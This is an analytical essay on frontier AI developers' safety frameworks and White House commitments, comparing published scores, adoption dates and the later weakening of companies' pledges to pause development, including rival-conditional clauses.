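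The closest test is a 2010 study by Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho of Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme that ran from 1995 to 2000, in which American electric utilities promised the Department of Energy that they would limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Participants as a whole did not cut emissions significantly more than other utilities, but those that joined at the start were more likely to make real reductions, while late joiners' participation was mostly symbolic. This fits the prediction about late adopters but fits the account of motives less well, because the early joiners had also faced more political pressure in their home states. Outside pressure seems to have led some companies to make a real effort and others to participate only symbolically.

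### Scores for twelve frameworks

There is no measure of what a safety framework achieves that compares to tonnes for emissions, so the evidence on AI developers consists mostly of scores for their documents. Zhu considers the most thorough scores to be those by Stelling and colleagues, who assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria.

The study's criteria are based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall under four equally weighted headings, which are identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three headings and another did it for governance, and two more checked every score. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the figures here come from a 2026 revision. Scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A hypothetical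 company that combined everyone's best practices would score 54%, up from 52% before the revision.

These percentages mean little by themselves. Before the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies against 42 practices that the British government had proposed, and reported that none met more than 82% of them. Nobody would conclude from the two studies that the best company had become less than half as careful. The order of the companies is more useful:

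| Company | First framework | Stelling and colleagues' score | METR's elements, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 34% | 9 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 33% | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 20% | 9 |
| Magic | July 2024 | 11% | 7 |
| Naver | 2024 | 10% | 5 |
| G42 | February 2025 | 24% | 9 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 21% | 9 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 18% | 9 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 18% | 8 |
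| xAI (draft) | February 2025 | 16% | 6 |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | 16% | 5 |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 8% | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. Here it would be −1 if scores fell with every later adoption, and near 0 if they tended neither to rise nor to fall. Calculated from the table, it is −0.38. The calculation treats the seven companies from February 2025 as tied, because a difference of a few days is not meaningful, and Magic and Naver as tied, because Naver's exact date is uncertain.

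The correlation is negative, as expected if late adopters do less, but with twelve companies a rough 95% interval runs from −0.8 to +0.25. If dates and scores were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about a fifth of the time. Replacing xAI's draft with its August 2025 framework changes the correlation only to −0.40.

The result also depends heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI. Without them the correlation is +0.18, so among the other ten companies the later adopters did slightly better, if anything. Removing only G42 instead strengthens the negative correlation to −0.46, which chance could still easily produce. G42's framework came third, and SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the scoring, had helped to write it. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for each score, but it is still a potential conflict of interest.

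The scores also don't account for how long each company has had to revise its framework. They are for the versions in force in late 2025, when Anthropic had been revising its framework for two years and Cohere's was less than a year old. Scoring each company's first version, or scoring all the frameworks at the same age, would be fairer.

Other measures point in the same direction but are no more conclusive. Later frameworks tend to include fewer of METR's elements (the correlation with adoption date is −0.32), but part of this is because METR took the elements from the first three frameworks. Among the rest, the frameworks from Magic and Naver average six elements and those from the February companies average just over seven.

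The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades appear to offer stronger support, but they are not an independent check because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. For safety frameworks, its panel gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D, which matches the order in which they adopted. Five companies would fall into that order by chance only once in 120 times. The index also leaves out the other seven adopters, including G42, which adopted late but did well, and Magic and Naver, which adopted early but did badly.

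The February companies did not stick more closely to the standard form, although the hospital study suggests that late adopters will. Three of them have all nine elements, while Nvidia and Cohere have about half. METR notes that those two also emphasise risks in particular areas of use rather than catastrophe. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes this variety as a problem for standardisation, but also as a chance to learn which approaches work best. Companies found it harder to conform in early 2025 because there was no settled form to copy.

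### Good ideas from smaller developers

Stelling and colleagues considered five companies leaders in model capability: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They found that the other seven companies received the highest scores on 16 of the 65 criteria, about a quarter. Five of those seven published in February 2025.

Some late adopters' frameworks contain specific provisions. G42 has a management committee for AI risk and promises a yearly external audit of whether it follows its framework. Amazon spends nearly three pages on security and names the encryption standards it uses. Nvidia promises regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. These companies could have written something much vaguer if they had only wanted to be seen with a framework.

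But Stelling and colleagues also offer a less flattering explanation. Companies with weaker models face less pressure to carry out what they promise, so an ambitious document constrains them less. G42's yearly audit is a useful case because it has a deadline. The company published its framework in February 2025, so the first audit should have taken place by early 2026. An outsider would learn more about symbolic adoption by asking for proof of that audit than by rereading the framework.

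### Promises to the White House

The 2023 White House commitments allow a comparison across more companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight followed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024. Each company made eight promises, ranging from security to research on social risks.

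*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on them using the company's own public documents up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%.

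The table breaks this down by promise, using the indicator scores in the paper:

| Promise | July 2023 companies | September 2023 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 100% | 97% |
| Public reporting | 76% | 61% |
| Sharing information on risks | 75% | 38% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 71% | 6% |
| Research on social risks | 71% | 41% |
| Red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) | 57% | 21% |
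| Work on society's greatest challenges | 43% | 33% |
| Security for model weights | 38% | 13% |

The July companies did better on all eight. The gap is fairly small for public reporting, which a company can do with documents alone, and much larger for red-teaming and for rewarding people who find flaws. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the later companies' adoption were symbolic. The near-perfect scores for marking audio and images mean less than they seem to, because many companies got them by not making audio or images. Apple, which does have models that make them, scored zero.

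The paper is inconsistent about Palantir. The indicator scores give it full marks for securing model weights, but the introduction lists it among eleven companies that scored zero, so the average for that promise is either 23% or 17%. If Palantir should have a zero, the September average falls from 45% to 43%, too little to matter. Before discussing their disagreements with colleagues, two scorers had given the same answer in 363 of 480 cases. If each scorer answered yes at about the same rate as in the final scores, Cohen's kappa is only about 0.51.

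Even so, the gap between the July and September companies is unlikely to be due to chance. If the date of signing made no difference, the two groups would separate this clearly only about 2% of the time. Extra time doesn't explain much of the gap either, since the July companies had 17 months before the cut-off and the September companies had 15. Apple had only five months, so its score is a poor guide to how late signatories behave.

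It is much less clear that signing early explains the difference. Six of the seven companies that signed in July were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and they averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection AI, scored 37%, below the average for the September signatories. Inflection is an unusual case because it lost most of its staff to Microsoft eight months after signing. But it is the only company in the data that signed early and was outside the Forum, and its score resembles a late signatory's.

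Wang and colleagues suggest that the promises suited the first companies' businesses better. They also note that only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company with good security that said nothing about it on its website would get the same zero as a company with bad security.

### When a short document is enough

A thin document may also suit a company whose models can't do much harm. A start-up with a weak model, for example, doesn't need a plan for AI systems that escape human control.

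The White House text shows how late signatories can take on promises written for other companies. In July 2023 the promises covered only models more powerful than the best then available, and the text named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's own best, so the promises now covered companies well behind the frontier. Wang and colleagues doubt that this made sense for all of them, because a company that develops hardly any models has few model weights to protect.

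The same doubt applies to the framework scores. Stelling and colleagues held all twelve companies to one standard, whereas Alaga and colleagues proposed grades that depend partly on whether a company's effort is "commensurate with the stakes", so a modest framework could earn a good grade if the risks were modest too. METR has written an example framework for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, which it lists in its collection of policies.

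Dividing the twelve companies by capability as well as date gives these average scores:

| | Five leading developers | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 2023 or 2024 | 29% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | 11% (Magic, Naver) |
| Published in February 2025 | 19% (Meta, xAI) | 17% (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft, Nvidia) |

Late adopters did less than early adopters among the leading developers, but more among the rest. The leading developers average 25% and the others 15%, while early and late adopters differ by only about four points. Capability therefore explains the scores better than adoption date does, although two of the four groups contain only two companies each.

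Not every thin framework can be justified as proportionate to the developer's models. xAI's models were among the most capable, yet it scored 5% for treating risks, the lowest of the twelve. The two-stage hypothesis fits xAI best, because xAI published its framework on the day of the deadline, as a draft for models it had not yet begun to develop.

The smaller companies' frameworks differ in whether they require more as models become more capable. Magic's policy was short, but it promised to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before the company deployed a frontier coding model. That plan is proportionate because the duties increase with the danger. Cohere's framework has no capability thresholds, and it leaves out the risk of models acting on their own because Cohere considered research on the subject too immature. That may be a reasonable view of its current models, but no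 test result would oblige Cohere to reconsider. G42's framework, published in the same month as Cohere's, does require stricter safeguards as capability rises, so late adopters do not always omit such requirements.

### What companies do after publishing

All of these scores measure how much a company has promised. Adoption is symbolic when the company does not carry out its framework, whether that framework is modest or ambitious. There is little public evidence on whether companies carry out their frameworks, and what exists does not separate early adopters from late ones.

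Neither implementation ratings nor missing safety reports show a clear difference between early and late adopters. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 ratings of implementation, based on the companies' own answers, gave Anthropic, the first adopter, the same rating as xAI, one of the last. The institute could not determine the extent of implementation at Google DeepMind, an early adopter, or Meta, a late one. Google and OpenAI, both early adopters, released models without a safety report in 2025, as did xAI.

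In the revisions Zhu traced, the early adopters (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Naver) made 203 material changes to existing commitments, and 82% of these weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For the late adopters (Meta, Microsoft and xAI), the share was 61% of 103 changes. The early adopters may have had more to withdraw, since they had usually promised more. The late adopters were less open about their changes. Meta and Microsoft did not clearly identify 71% of their material changes, compared with 62% for the early adopters, and xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

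Amazon, Cohere, G42 and Nvidia are missing from this comparison because Zhu found only one version of each of their frameworks, though all four had said they would update them. The lack of updates by September 2026, 19 months after publication, could mean that the documents still suited the companies or that nobody there had needed to consult them.

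## How weakened commitments spread

A company that publishes a framework because its rivals have one might also weaken it because its rivals have weakened theirs. Weakening may therefore spread from company to company as adoption did, though not necessarily in the same order.

### Modelling retreat

A hazard model can describe the weakening of commitments as well as their adoption, with each revision that weakens a commitment counted as an event. A company can weaken a commitment more than once, so it stays in the data after the first time. Only companies that have adopted the commitment are at risk of weakening it.

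The at-risk set for a commitment consists of the companies that have made it and could therefore weaken it. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the twelve published frameworks, so the other four companies had no such pledge to weaken. A company that drops the pledge leaves the set until it makes a new pledge.

The equation needs two terms for earlier weakenings:

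logit(h) = a + b × traits + c × rivals' recent weakenings + d × own earlier weakenings

Here h is the probability that a company weakens the commitment in a given month. The coefficient c is positive if weakening spreads between companies, and d is positive if a company that has weakened a commitment once finds it easier to do so again. It makes sense to count rivals' weakenings only over a recent period, such as the previous six months, so that the count can fall as well as rise.

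Companies also differ in how often they revise their frameworks. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while some companies have apparently never revised theirs. A company that never revises its framework can't weaken the written commitments, even if it has stopped following them. Researchers should therefore estimate separately whether a company revises its framework in a given month and whether the revision weakens any commitment. The yearly reviews that California's SB 53 requires directly affect whether a company revises.

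### What counts as weakening

A revision weakens a commitment if, in at least one situation, the new text lets the company do something the old text forbade or skip something it required. It clarifies a commitment if the company's duties stay the same in every situation. It adds scope if the company takes on a new duty or covers a new danger. One revision can do all three, so the coder should judge each commitment separately and not let an addition cancel a weakening.

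Anthropic publishes a description of each update to its policy, which makes it a good test of the rule:

| Date | Change | Code |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Evaluations due every six months instead of every three | Weakening |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Weakening |
| 2 April 2026 | Policy now states that Anthropic may pause even when not required to | Clarification |
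| 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, may request outside review of risk reports | Added scope |

The May 2025 change counts as a weakening under the rule, although Anthropic called it a minor revision and it may have been minor in practice. Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first activated the safeguards in question.

Another change from 2 April 2026 is harder to code. Anthropic had set a threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or only doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic confirmed that it meant the rate of improvement. A model would probably double productivity first, because research also depends on computing power, so anyone who had read the threshold as being about productivity would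 code the change as a weakening. Anthropic considers it a clarification. The coders should record both readings.

### Five revisions at four companies

The table shows the main changes to what four companies promised to do if they could not make a model safe enough.

| Company and date | Old rule | New rule | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 4 February 2025 | Put work on hold, or take other steps to ensure that safeguards come first | A hold is one possible response | Some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them |
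| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | Deploy only if the risk after safeguards is medium or lower, and develop further only if it is high or lower | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk, but OpenAI may relax them if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones | A rival's release would raise the risk that exists anyway |
| Google DeepMind, 22 September 2025 | A hold is one possible response | No mention of a hold; rivals' weaker safeguards can help justify a release | A similar model would add little risk |
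| Anthropic, 24 February 2026 | Do not train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Delay only in certain competitive situations | A pause by one company could leave the least careful developers in front |
| Meta, 8 April 2026 | Stop development if a critical risk cannot be mitigated | Apply a table of measures, with no separate promise to stop | None given for this change |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) already let the company choose other protocols over a hold, provided that no model reached a dangerous level of capability without adequate security. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) has only a response plan that "may involve" a hold. In its introduction, the company added that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company's announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025),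 emphasised stronger security instead. The revision was mixed, because the new version also recommended a security level for each dangerous capability, which the first had left for later.

The third version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), omits the sentences about a hold and about depending on others. But it lets the company consider whether similarly capable public models have few safeguards, in which case its own release would add little risk. METR still counted this version as having conditions for halting development, presumably because the company lists criteria that a model has to meet before development continues. The company introduced those criteria with "for example", which left room for others. It deleted those words in the next version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which made the rule stricter.

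The rival clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change and remains more protective than the rival. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to a changing frontier. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. A less conspicuous passage may matter more. When OpenAI's safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the baseline risk from rivals' models, and the passage does not require the company to announce how much this affected the decision.

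Anthropic's version 3.0 was a much larger change. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the latter unilaterally. In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if it can't yet show that it has contained catastrophic risk but has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind.

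The same revision that weakened Anthropic's promises of restraint also requires it to disclose more. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and it must say when it considers those risks significant in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

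It is less certain that Meta weakened its commitment. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* said that the company would stop development and apply a table of measures if it could not mitigate a critical risk. The corresponding sentence in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* mentions only the table, so the commitment is weaker only if the table no longer requires a stop. Meta also made its thresholds stricter. The earlier ones depended on whether a model would uniquely enable an attack, which becomes less likely once rivals' models can do the same. The new ones depend on whether it would substantially contribute to an attack. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "more rigorous", which is true of the thresholds.

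By these dates, Google DeepMind weakened its rule first. OpenAI did so 70 days after Google DeepMind, Anthropic 385 days after and Meta 428 days after. The order changes if we count from when each company adopted its own rule: Google DeepMind took about 9 months to weaken it, Meta 14, OpenAI 16 and Anthropic 29. The order also depends on which commitment is counted. By October 2024 Anthropic's policy already had a footnote that let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so Anthropic had such a clause before Google DeepMind or OpenAI did. Given that footnote, Anthropic overstated the change when it described its previous policy as making commitments regardless of what others did.

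### The index's finding

The Future of Life Institute similarly found in its summer 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached red lines, and that some cited conditions about competitors. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The index covers nine companies, but only five had frameworks to retreat from, and the finding applies to four of those. The fifth, xAI, had promised less to begin with. The word "voided" also fits some companies better than others. A reviewer used a similar term for Google DeepMind, but OpenAI still requires safeguards before deploying a model with high capability and while developing one with critical capability, unless it invokes the rival clause.

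Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. This is a good reason to treat the grades with some caution, but it matters less for the pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

### What a rival clause shows

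As with adoption, dates alone can't show whether one company's retreat caused another's. Google DeepMind and OpenAI may both have been reacting to stronger competition from DeepSeek, or to a change of government in Washington. A clause about rivals in a company's policy is more direct evidence. The company says in advance that a rival's conduct could change its own, so the direction of influence is clear.

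Suppose companies A and B both have safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and each is allowed to relax them as long as they stay stronger than any careless rival's. Company C then releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that score 3. A and B could now both move down towards 3. A researcher who knew only the dates of the changes might conclude that B followed A, when both were responding to C. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent the full drop, but only if OpenAI judges that risk correctly.

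These clauses are only permissions, so they show that retreat could spread between companies, not that it has. Outsiders could also see some of the clauses being used more easily than others. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its rival clause, which would give researchers a dated event with a stated cause. Anthropic would have to explain in a risk report how comparisons with competitors affected its decision. Google DeepMind could take a rival's weak safeguards into account without a separate announcement.

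Tying a company's commitments to its competitors' actions can also raise standards. Under Anthropic's appendix, if a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it. It does not have to delay a model in the meantime, so this duty is weaker than the duty to delay.

Some evidence suggests that the companies read each other's rules. In a footnote to its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind cites both Anthropic's policy and the OpenAI announcement that introduced the rival clause. In that version, Google DeepMind also wrote for the first time that rivals' weak safeguards could make the "marginal risk" of a release low, the same term OpenAI uses as the heading for its clause. This doesn't prove that Google DeepMind took the idea from OpenAI, because its February version already let it adjust security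 levels for a model no more capable than others that were widely available.

When the companies discussed pausing in mid-2026, they attached similar conditions. The institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. But none offered to stop first, and each wanted several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify.

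### The companies' case and the replies

Anthropic's main argument is that total risk depends on all developers. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. It also told Business Insider, according to Firstpost, that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

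Anthropic's second argument is that the thresholds proved hard to measure. In its announcement of version 3.0, it explained that its models now pass most quick biology tests, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the result was ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic also doubted that a company could meet the strictest requirements alone, citing RAND's judgement that security good enough to stop the most capable states is not currently possible.

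Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but it is still a serious problem, because a rule that attaches extremely burdensome consequences to one test result gives the testers a reason to avoid that result.

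The argument about measurement is the weakest of these. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, and by its own account this worked at a reasonable cost. A developer can therefore follow a strict rule despite uncertainty. But uncertainty does weaken Anthropic's attempt to persuade governments and rivals that they should act too. Another possible solution to Karnofsky's problem is to have outsiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

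The argument about rivals is better, but every developer can use it. If each believes the others are less careful, each has a reason to continue, and nobody pauses. The argument is also weaker against a short pause than against an open-ended one. Anthropic could, for example, have promised to delay a dangerous model for up to three months. That would have limited what it could lose to rivals without making the whole promise depend on what rivals did.

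Critics also object to what replaced the old rule. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will rely on arguments that seem reasonable to the company. Gallagher, drawing on The Midas Project's tracking of company policies, adds that Anthropic's separate compliance framework for SB 53 is thinner, so the detailed policy was never the legally binding one. But she agrees with much of Anthropic's diagnosis. She thinks the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and that the remedy is substantive standards that bind every developer and that outsiders check.

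### Drift or learning

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for this kind of retreat, normalisation of deviance. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal failed. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights. Without anyone having to be reckless, the damage came to seem more acceptable each time the shuttle returned safely, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

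Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of such drift: pressure to produce, false reassurance from past success, organisational barriers that keep warnings from decision-makers, and the erosion of independent oversight. They find signs of all four at AI companies. For example, companies treat a release without disaster as evidence that the tests were good enough, and they write and enforce their own scaling policies.

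One of Anthropic's changes looks a lot like drift. In 2024 the company finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the deadline to six months. But Anthropic said the extra days had allowed better testing and a longer interval would prevent rushed work. If that is right, the company learned that its original rule was badly designed. Version 3.0 of its policy fits less well, because drift happens in small steps that people barely notice, and Anthropic rewrote the policy openly and gave its reasons.

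Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that revision histories are consistent both with normalisation and with organisations learning and adapting under difficult conditions. They propose to tell the two apart by the timing and direction of revisions. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and make thresholds more precise or stricter. If normalisation is occurring, revisions should follow competitive events, become more permissive and entrench the clauses about rivals.

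This is a sensible test, but it will be hard to run. A rival's new model is both a competitive event and new information about what models can do, and rivals release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after one. The direction of change is easier to classify, and so far it is mixed. Clauses about rivals did become entrenched. Google DeepMind kept its wording on marginal risk in April 2026, and Anthropic still had its appendix on competitors in July. But some other changes look more like learning. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April version, the company also began to track some risks at lower levels of capability and raised its security standard for misuse risks.

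### Caution in late 2026

In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI did not make the decision conditional on what its rivals did, which shows that one company can exercise restraint despite competition. OpenAI gave up little, though, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Holding back one release is also much easier than halting development.

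A record built only from frameworks would miss this decision, because OpenAI could make it without changing its policy. Delayed and cancelled releases need their own column, with the date and the company's stated reason. Researchers could then check whether other developers become more likely to hold back a model after a rival does. The cases will be hard to find, because a company that quietly cancels an unannounced model leaves no public date.

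DeepSeek's December 2026 policy is another move towards caution, and it makes DeepSeek the newest company with a framework that could later be weakened. Because the policy's tiers move with rivals' releases, its requirements can also loosen without any revision to the text, leaving researchers who code policy changes with nothing to record.
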